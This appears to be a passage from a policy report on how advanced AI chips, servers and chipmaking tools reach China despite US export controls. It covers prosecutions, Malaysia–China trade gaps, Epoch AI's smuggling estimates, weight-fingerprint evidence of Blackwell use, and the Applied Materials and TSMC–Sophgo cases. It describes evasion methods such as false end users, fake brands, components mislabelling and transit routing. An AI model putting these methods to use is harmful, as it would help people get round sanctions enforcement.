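| Supermicro | $2.5 billion bought by Company-1, at least $510 million of servers allegedly diverted | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Company-1 was the end user and still had the servers | Company audit, Commerce inspection, camera footage | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges, with trial in March 2027; Chang has not appeared |
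| Gatekeeper: Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million including attempts, about $50 million to China | US, Singapore and Malaysia, China and Hong Kong | Wrong goods and wrong recipients | Shipping papers, payments from China | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | – | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong | Fake brand, generic parts and false customers | Federal detention of equipment | Both pleaded not guilty |
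| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order, then an order for 500 more servers | US, Thailand, China (planned) | Thai companies were the end users | Seller's and chipmaker's checks, text messages | Charged in March 2026; neither sale went through |
| Lui | More than $300 million | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Permitted end users and destinations | Purchase records, email to a Malaysian official | Indicted in September 2026 |
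| Ho and three others | 400 A100s, $3.89 million in payments | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Fake contracts and falsified papers | Agents stopped 50 H200s | Charged in November 2025 |
| Geng and Yang | Tens of millions of dollars | US, Malaysia, China | – | Payments from China | Charged in 2025 |

The values measure different things, so their sum is hard to interpret. Dennis's total of about $974 million combines servers that allegedly reached China with attempted exports and bank transfers.

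None of the alleged schemes depended on a false country of origin. "SANDKYAN" was a false brand, which is a different matter.

False buyers and destinations appear much more often than false descriptions, which matches the research on Russian sanctions. Better product codes at the American border would therefore help with a scheme like the one alleged against Gong, but would do little about the ones alleged against Lui and the Supermicro defendants, because those servers could leave the United States under the correct code.

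Banks can sometimes see a mismatch that customs can't, between the source of a payment and the declared destination of the goods. Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, and the Florida group allegedly took payments from China while using fake contracts. An unexplained Chinese payment for goods supposedly going to Malaysia would be a good reason to ask questions. But there is no such mismatch if a company in the transit country pays. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two companies in Malaysia, which would have looked consistent with a Malaysian sale.

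The seller and the chipmaker probably had the best chance to act in time, because they could investigate the customer before shipping anything, though they also stood to lose the sale.

### Diversion that US prosecutors are less likely to see

These cases are a poor sample of smuggling as a whole. Each involves an American seller, warehouse, company or resident, which gives US investigators records to subpoena and people to arrest. Chang's absence from court illustrates how much harder it is to pursue someone abroad, even after an indictment.

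A Taiwanese manufacturer might sell servers to a Malaysian company that secretly sends them to China. This can also break US law, but the payments may never pass through an American company, and all the witnesses may live abroad. US prosecutors could easily miss such schemes even if they were the most common kind.

Other countries have also begun to bring cases. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over alleged illegal exports of AI servers. The nine reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Singapore has also charged people over server sales. These cases extend the sample beyond the United States, but it still covers only places where a government chose to investigate.

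The sample may also exaggerate how often smugglers lie about what the goods are. That lie is most useful when chips leave the United States for a forbidden destination, and those are the shipments that American officers can open. Servers shipped from Taiwan through a permitted country may not need a false label until much later, if at all.

Careless smugglers are probably also more likely to be prosecuted, because they leave more evidence. Zheng and Kelly discussed their plans in text messages, and Sun allegedly prepared dummy servers in front of cameras. Cases that begin with a blocked purchase, however, can make smuggling look less successful than it is, because the servers never left the seller.

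For these reasons, the cases are much better evidence of how diversion can work than of how common each method is. Four of the six investigations involve a route through Malaysia, but this does not mean that two-thirds of smuggled chips go that way. Malaysia may appear often because smugglers prefer it, because investigators focus on it, or because buyers there purchase many servers.

The cases also lag behind current practice. Prosecutors charged Lui and the Zheng group in 2026 over conduct mostly from 2023 and 2024. All the dated shipments in these cases predate 19 November 2026, when exporting most advanced AI servers to Malaysia began to require a licence. A false statement about an end user in Malaysia may now have to go to BIS as well as to the seller. Smugglers could respond by lying to BIS, moving to a country without the requirement, or leaving the American seller out of the transaction.

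## How much reaches China: trade statistics and estimates

Adding up the prosecutions gives a poor estimate of how many chips reach China, because nobody knows how many schemes investigators missed. Researchers have looked for evidence of other shipments in trade statistics, Chinese procurement notices, the resale market inside China and, most recently, the AI models that Chinese companies publish.

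### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting $0.6 billion of servers to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

The difference is $3.2 billion. In the logarithmic form that economists use for the evasion gap, it is ln(0.6) − ln(3.8), or about −1.85, which means China's figure is about 6.3 times Malaysia's. One would expect a negative gap if exporters were hiding the destination. The gap is also very large compared with the effect of the trade that went missing between Europe and Russia's neighbours in 2022, which shifted the figures by a little over 0.4 on the same scale.

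Malaysia had enough servers and chips for $3.2 billion worth to have been diverted. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, shortly after the United States extended its chip controls, according to Tom's Hardware. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* puts Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to Malaysia at $3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Exports in April were another $2.74 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The total from January 2024 to April 2025 is therefore about $10 billion, and a two-year gap of $3.2 billion would be less than a third of that. Even if the whole gap were diverted AI hardware, most of the equipment probably stayed in Malaysia or went somewhere other than China.

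Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling. The caution is appropriate, because two countries' trade records can disagree for many innocent reasons.

### Freight, prices and goods in transit

The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* includes freight and insurance in import values but not in export values, but these add little to the price of an AI server. A server with eight AI chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so air freight at $10 a kilogram would cost $1,300, less than half a percent of the roughly $280,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid per server. To explain the gap, freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the goods.

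Price differences matter more, because a Malaysian exporter might declare what it paid for a server while the Chinese importer declares the much higher price it paid a smuggler. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The premium has since grown for the newest hardware. The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips now sells for more than double the American price. Doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained, and the part explained by smugglers' markups would still reflect smuggling.

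Malaysia also has free zones, where companies can store and forward goods without formally importing them. Statistical offices commonly leave out goods that only pass through a country, so a Taiwanese server that spent a week in an airport warehouse might never appear in Malaysia's export figures. This could make Malaysia's export figure too low even if nobody lied, but it would not inflate China's figure for imports from Malaysia, because China should record the server as an import from Taiwan.

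Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transit or transship AI chips of US origin, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). Permit applications could therefore cover some shipments that Malaysia's export statistics omit, though smugglers are unlikely to apply.

### Hong Kong and the product codes

Trade through Hong Kong is a more serious problem for the comparison. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells $100 million of servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, while mainland China records an import of Malaysian goods. The two countries' figures for their trade with each other then differ by $100 million, even though every declaration was true.

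An analyst can check this by adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong to the $0.6 billion. If those exports were worth billions, much of the gap could disappear. That would clear the exporters if the servers were ordinary office models, but advanced AI servers need an American licence to be shipped to Hong Kong, just as they do to Shenzhen.

Nvidia's servers are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones in trade statistics because both fall under product code 8471.50. The Taiwanese data that many news stories rely on are even broader. TrendForce explains that these data go only to the four-digit level, where heading 8471 covers everything from budget notebooks to Nvidia's most expensive machines.

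A broad code can inflate both countries' totals, but it does not by itself create a gap between them. If Malaysia sold $2 billion of office servers directly to China, both countries should record $2 billion. A gap appears when the two sides choose different codes for the same goods. For example, an exporter could declare a nearly complete machine as parts, under 8473.30, while the importer declares it as a server. Comparing the combined totals for computers and parts would remove a gap caused by this kind of honest disagreement.

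It would not remove every false declaration. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 AI servers whose papers described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment declared as electric components. Servers like these would have widened the gap if they had reached China and the importer had described them correctly.

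If China's figure was already about six times Malaysia's in 2021, before the chip controls, bookkeeping is the more likely explanation. A gap that opened in late 2023 and widened after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, would be much stronger evidence of diversion.

### Why does China record the servers as Malaysian?

The biggest difficulty is that import records generally classify goods by country of origin, while export records classify them by destination. China should therefore count a Taiwanese server that only passed through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, not Malaysia.

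The $3.8 billion should therefore exclude the simplest kind of diversion, in which someone flies Taiwanese servers to Kuala Lumpur, repacks them and sends them to China with their true origin on the form. This table shows what each country would probably record in several cases:

| What happens to the server | Malaysian record | Chinese record | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian factory makes it and sells it openly to China | Export to China | Import from Malaysia | None |
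| A Malaysian factory makes it and sells it through Hong Kong | Export to Hong Kong | Import from Malaysia | Widens it without smuggling |
| A Malaysian factory makes it and a smuggler hides the destination | Export elsewhere, or nothing | Import from Malaysia | Widens it |
| A smuggler diverts a Taiwanese server and the importer declares its true origin | Export elsewhere, or nothing | Import from Taiwan | None |
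| A smuggler diverts a Taiwanese server and the importer declares it as Malaysian | Export elsewhere, or nothing | Import from Malaysia | Widens it |
| A smuggler hides the server at both borders | Nothing under the server code | Nothing under the server code | None |

The gap can therefore overstate smuggling, because it includes lawful trade through Hong Kong. It can also understate smuggling, because it leaves out servers honestly labelled as Taiwanese and anything that entered China undeclared.

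Some of the servers may have been made in Malaysia. TrendForce calls Malaysia a major hub for AI server production and names Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn as companies that the permit rule might affect. A factory that builds an Nvidia board (8473) into a complete server (8471) changes the four-digit tariff heading, so Chinese customs could reasonably treat the server as Malaysian. In that case the importer's declaration would be accurate, and only the exporter would have lied, by misstating the destination.

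Other importers may have declared the wrong origin. A Chinese buyer who receives a server in an unmarked box with an invoice from a Malaysian company might write "Malaysia" as the origin. Importers also had a financial reason to do so in April 2025, when China was charging tariffs of 125% on American goods. Prosecutors say many of the servers in the Supermicro case were assembled in the United States, and declaring that truthfully could have made them far more expensive to import.

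The gap looks too large to be explained by freight or ordinary price differences, though Hong Kong and the product codes could account for a lot of it. The gap is good evidence that something unusual was happening on this route, and a reason for Malaysian and Chinese customs to compare individual declarations. The $3.2 billion is much weaker as an estimate of the value of smuggled AI chips.

### Individual shipments and university purchases

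Shipment records sometimes name the chip, which avoids the problem of broad codes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

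An earlier investigation of such records by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research project, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran through Etron, a Vietnamese company that sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to a Hong Kong firm in 2024. According to the trade data, Vietnam had received some of its A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. The six shipments may overlap with the 50 that C4ADS counted, so adding the two totals could count some shipments twice.

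The C4ADS total is about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia and China, but the rest of the gap may also include diverted chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and it writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. A search for "H100" misses a server described as an "adapter" and any shipment that nobody declared. Coverage also varies widely between countries, because some sell detailed shipment data and others keep it confidential.

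Shipment records therefore tend to capture people who accurately described the restricted chips they shipped to a restricted destination. These are probably small traders who did not know or care about American law, or who thought nobody was looking. The organisers of a $500 million scheme have more reason to disguise their goods, so a sample of honest descriptions is likely to miss the shipments that matter most.

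Chinese procurement notices provide evidence from the buyers' side. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), an average of about $30,000 a chip. The buyers were in cities from Beijing to Kunming and often bought from regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised.

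Individual contracts can be very small. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Other contracts included a few chips in a large order for many products. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal. The United States restricted the A800, an export version of the A100, in 2023. The university's tender had not led to a contract when C4ADS recorded it, so it is evidence of demand but not delivery.

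A purchase in 2025 does not prove that someone smuggled the chip that year. Chinese companies could lawfully import A100s until 2022 and A800s until late 2023, and a reseller may have kept some or bought them second-hand. H100s and newer chips are better evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia never had general permission to sell them to China after the controls began.

Larger searches have found many more notices. C4ADS had earlier reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents with The New York Times and found that some buyers were on the US Entity List. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies involved in the purchases. The records include H100s. Costello concludes that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not stop the military from getting chips. These findings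 are strong evidence that restricted chips are available in China, but the number of chips cannot be worked out from the number of notices. Private companies, which probably buy far more than universities do, also seldom publish their orders.

### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion cases

Researchers estimating the total have to make an assumption about smuggling that nobody has observed. Epoch AI uses two models, one starting with chips that left the legitimate supply chain and the other with chips on sale inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two models should produce similar estimates.

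The diversion model begins with a database of allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalent total. The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with chips that reporters could not locate, accounts for 111,000.

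Epoch AI then reduces the allegations, because some may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It treats the Supermicro case as a diversion of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers, and Megaspeed as anything from no chips to 50,000. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a middle value of 80%. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected:

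total smuggled = alleged diversion × share that is real and reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain number, but midpoints show roughly how it works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. Multiplying the total of 191,000 by the 80% discount factor gives 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives 612,000. The model's published median is lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

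The detection rate has an enormous effect. This table uses the same 153,000 throughout and takes China's legally imported and domestically made capacity as 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which follows from Epoch AI's comparison of the allegations with that supply:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
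| 25% | 612,000 | 34% |
| 40% | 383,000 | 24% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 14% |

Smuggling could be the main source of China's AI computing or a fairly modest supplement, depending on the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI gives inconsistent ranges for this rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The discrepancy has a limited effect because both versions have a middle value of about 25%, and the high end of the detection rate affects only the low end of the estimated total.

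Epoch AI bases the 25% figure on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. If investigators catch a repeat offender, they can use old invoices and messages to uncover years of earlier deliveries.

That argument is plausible, but it applies best to sellers within reach of American investigators. A scheme run entirely between Taiwan, Malaysia and China may leave few records that a US court can obtain. However, large schemes attract more attention than small ones, so the share of chips detected, which the model uses, could be much higher than the share of smugglers caught. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

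The total depends heavily on the unresolved Megaspeed case. With the other midpoints unchanged, it would be about 434,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and about 790,000 if all of them did.

With a fixed detection rate, each newly discovered scheme also raises the model's estimate of undetected smuggling by more than the size of the scheme. Suppose prosecutors uncovered an old scheme that had moved 100,000 H100-equivalents. With the 80% discount and a detection rate of 25%, the estimated total would rise by 320,000. But the discovery would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of past smuggling than assumed, so the detection rate should rise too.

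Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly higher than 300,000. This seems a little too confident, because the diversion model's 90% range extends well below that figure and most of the allegations remain unproven.

### The estimate from the resale market

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists have been able to count some vendors because selling restricted chips is not illegal there. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11.

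The model assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because reporters published fewer counts that year. It assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This range is wide because the known deals vary so much. Epoch AI's evidence includes a student with six chips and a broker who arranged the sale of 2,400. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes the larger deal, in which an appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. That is $50,000 a chip, about twice the price in the larger diversion cases.

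Middle values for 2024 would be about 75 vendors with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. The model assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market, because some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor. Dividing by 0.82 raises the figure to about 146,000. The model's average is higher because a few very large sellers raise it.

Epoch AI's model allows for higher sales per vendor from April to July 2025, when the United States had cut off H20 sales to China and Beijing had not yet restricted the chip. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months and that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a vendor could sell at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year during the ban.

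For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their random draws, giving the diversion model more weight because its evidence for individual cases is better. The combined median is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range deserves some scepticism because it is narrower than either model's own. Averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range if their errors are unrelated, but both models rely on news reports, and the Financial Times' evidence on resale may include servers from the Supermicro case. If reporters have exaggerated the trade or missed a large part of it, both models will be wrong in the same direction. The models' agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

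### Earlier estimates and the Malaysian gap

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), later estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure as the starting point for an estimate covering 2025.

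Epoch AI reran the earlier calculations to put them on the same basis as its own. The brackets show 90% ranges, in thousands:

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136 [17–772] | 169 [66–440] |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216 [123–388] | 280 [110–751] |
| Both years, chips | CNAS and ChinaTalk: 378 [191–1,012] | 466 [211–1,086] |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103 [13–599] | 159 [64–419] |
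| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312 [176–565] | 480 [189–1,289] |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452 [194–1,300] | 663 [294–1,593] |

Over both years, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing capacity. The gap is larger in computing capacity because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips were more powerful. For 2024, it assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each of which counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

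Each estimate's median falls within the ranges of the other two, but the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three of the earlier analysts commented on Epoch AI's work. The same mistake about how many vendors exist or how much each one sells could easily affect all three estimates.

The trade gap is a partial check that uses different data. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers corresponds to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or $17,700 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the Chinese figures include a resale premium of 50% to 100%, the gap would represent between 90,000 and 120,000.

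Even if the whole gap were smuggled AI hardware, it would amount to between 14% and 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The remaining chips would have had to come through other countries, enter China as Taiwanese goods, or cross the border under another code or undeclared, all of which is quite possible. The trade data are equally compatible with a total of 660,000 and with half that number.

These totals stop at the end of 2025 and cover only hardware inside China, which excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The grey-market price that The Star reports for December 2026 implies a premium above the 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI assumed, which suggests that smuggled chips have become harder to get. But greater demand for AI computing would also push the price up, even if smugglers were delivering more chips.

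### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) examined models that Chinese companies have published for anyone to download. It found that six of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, probably began on Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China requires a licence, and nobody has reported that the United States granted one.

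The method uses the random values that an AI model's weights have before training. Weights are the numbers that make up most of a model, and training gradually adjusts them. Software generates the initial values from a number called a seed, and on a graphics processor their arrangement can depend on how many processor cores share the work. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores of the relevant kind, while the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training changes the weights but does not completely erase the original pattern.

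The researchers recovered traces of the initial values and searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for one that would reproduce them. With so many attempts, they expected the best match from luck alone to reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, they reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips. The only alternative they could identify was specially configured AMD hardware, which they ruled out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considered very unlikely for the others.

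The older models make the result more convincing. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, matches Hopper, the generation of the H100, and both of its V4 models match Blackwell. Moonshot's models changed from Hopper to Blackwell between January and July 2026, and Ant Group's between August and October. The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and several others still match Hopper. Those Hopper matches provide little evidence about smuggling, because the method cannot distinguish a restricted H100 from the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023.

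The identification of the chip thus looks reliable, at least for the start of training. It is less certain that Blackwell chips were used for the rest of training, because a company could create the initial weights on one machine and train them on another, although it usually has little reason to. The six models may also come from only five training runs, since Kimi K3.1-Pro shares a seed with Kimi K3 and may be a later version of it.

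Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", how the companies got access or whether anyone broke export controls. The weights would contain the same pattern whether the computer was in Hangzhou or Johor, and a company can copy the trained weights across a border over the internet.

Renting computers abroad is a realistic alternative to smuggling. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around the chip controls through the cloud and also buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully. Foreign data centres are large enough to make this plausible. Unemployment Labs estimates that the five training runs used a total of about 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which would be at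 least three times as many as all five runs needed.

The finding can add only a little to the estimates of smuggling. Even if all the chips were in China, they would be equivalent to roughly 16,500 to 23,000 H100s, about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate and less than a tenth of its lower bound. The labs may well have used other Blackwell chips for experiments and for serving customers, but the published weights contain no evidence of this.

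All six models came out before the November 2026 rule restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. If the labs trained the models abroad, the chips they used may never have entered China, and neither customs statistics nor a count of smuggled chips would include them.

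## Chipmaking tools, contract-made chips and memory

China needs fewer smuggled AI chips if it can make its own. To do that, Chinese companies need either chipmaking machines or a foreign manufacturer willing to make the chips they design, plus very fast memory to package with the processors. The United States restricts China's access to all three, but each leaks through the controls in a different way.

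A chipmaking machine is hard to smuggle. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the Chinese foundry (contract chipmaker) SMIC bought 180 tools from the American company Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020. They cost about $1.4 billion, or nearly $8 million each. Such a tool travels in several crates and usually needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it, so the manufacturer generally knows which factory has it. An AI server is easier to divert because it costs a few hundred thousand dollars and works for anyone who can power and cool it. Spare parts and memory are even easier to divert because they are small and pass through many distributors.

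A toolmaker would struggle to sell a tool to a fictitious Malaysian company and then have engineers service it in Shanghai. So a toolmaker that wants to keep a restricted customer has more reason to look for a legal argument, as Applied Materials did.

### The Korean assembly line

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It built the main equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on customers such as SMIC, the company began planning a "dual-build" process. It would start each machine in Gloucester, finish it at a subsidiary in South Korea and ship it to China from there.

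The last direct shipment without a licence left on 21 September 2020. Four days later BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC these machines. A manager wrote the next day that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. In December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to all items subject to US export law.

Applied Materials also applied for licences to ship directly, but it feared that SMIC would not wait. Another manager wrote that several competitors were "knocking on their door" and offering immediate delivery. The company stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether.

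Between March 2021 and June 2022, the Korean subsidiary sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters without a licence. BIS also counted two attempted shipments, which brought the total value to about $126 million. Workers in Korea added parts to the half-built machines and tested them, but nearly all the parts had also come from Gloucester. One type of module was only stored in Korea before going on to China.

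The company's trade compliance staff thought this was legal because they applied substantial transformation, the customs test of origin. They reasoned that if the Korean work turned the parts into a new article, the machine was foreign-made and could fall outside US export law. They wrote a checklist that gave heavy weight to hours of labour. When a shipment passed, they manually overrode the block their software had placed on sales to SMIC.

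BIS answered that substantial transformation appears nowhere in the export regulations. The machines were American because Applied Materials had begun making them in the United States and had sent the remaining parts from there. The *de minimis* exemption for low American content did not apply, because it covers only foreign-made goods. Labour costs would not have counted under that rule anyway.

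Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows. BIS imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports but suspended it on condition that the company pays on time and completes two audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left the company, according to BIS (2026). Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

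A fine of twice the sales value may deter sellers less than its size suggests. A seller that makes a 50% profit on such sales breaks even if BIS catches one scheme in four. The suspended ban is probably the greater threat to Applied Materials, which earned about 90% of its revenue abroad.

Arnold & Porter write that BIS cited evidence of "active evasion", but the order repeatedly describes a misunderstanding of the law. Both descriptions are partly right, since the company plainly moved the work because of the restrictions but also seems to have believed the move made the sales lawful. BIS does not accuse it of hiding SMIC's name, which sets the case apart from the server prosecutions.

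The consulting firm BRG's *(Don’t Be) Too Clever by Half* (2026) concludes that export controls follow "the goods and the end user, not the route". That describes this case well but goes a little further than BIS did. BIS relied on the fact that production began in the United States and that the Korean work used "little or no" foreign content shipped from elsewhere. If a company built an implanter in Korea mostly from Korean and Japanese parts, the machine could be foreign-made. If so, BIS would have to rely on the *de minimis* rule or the foreign direct product rule. The order does not specify how many foreign parts would make a machine foreign-made, so a company may still have a reason to move real production abroad.

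### Parts and unlisted affiliates

According to BIS, US export law did not cover two parts of each implanter, the enclosure and the "factory interface", even though nobody could safely operate the machine without them. These parts provide automation and safety features. Applied Materials had them made in Asia and shipped them from Singapore to SMIC, where workers joined them to the equipment from Massachusetts.

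Many industries use ordinary components such as pumps, valves and power supplies, so a distributor may not know that a customer wants one for a chip factory. Investigators can limit their search for a missing implanter to chip factories, but a missing valve could be almost anywhere, which makes it much harder to estimate how many parts reach restricted buyers.

A restricted company may also be able to buy through its affiliates. BIS put SMIC and six subsidiaries on the Entity List in December 2020, but Applied Materials kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list. BIS mentions these sales without charging the company over them, so they were presumably legal. If an unlisted affiliate then passed a US-controlled tool to a listed one, that in-country transfer would need a licence, but the seller and BIS might not find out about it, especially if the two factories were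 close together.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension of its own ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations for the same two months, and attributes the decision to trade talks between the two governments. The Affiliates Rule looks like part of that bargain, so its future may depend more on trade negotiations than on how much equipment leaks through affiliates.

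The gap could matter for Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei is building its own chip factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. It estimates that SMIC's capacity to make its most advanced chips will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

### How TSMC made silicon for Huawei

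Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips openly from TSMC since 2020, because US controls cover chips that TSMC makes for Huawei with American technology. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that the die (the piece of silicon cut from a wafer before packaging) inside came from TSMC.

TSMC had been making a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million in wafers for Sophgo. He described Sophgo as a front company that ordered the dies as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the number of chips at nearly 3 million.

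Sophgo denies any direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report meant to show that it was not involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Even if true, the denial would not rule out a middleman. The teardown is strong evidence that Huawei got the silicon but does not show who passed it on.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported in April that the penalty could be $1 billion or more. That figure is consistent with the House committee's account, because the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales and TSMC made about $500 million of wafers. In August 2026 the committee still described the penalty as potential.

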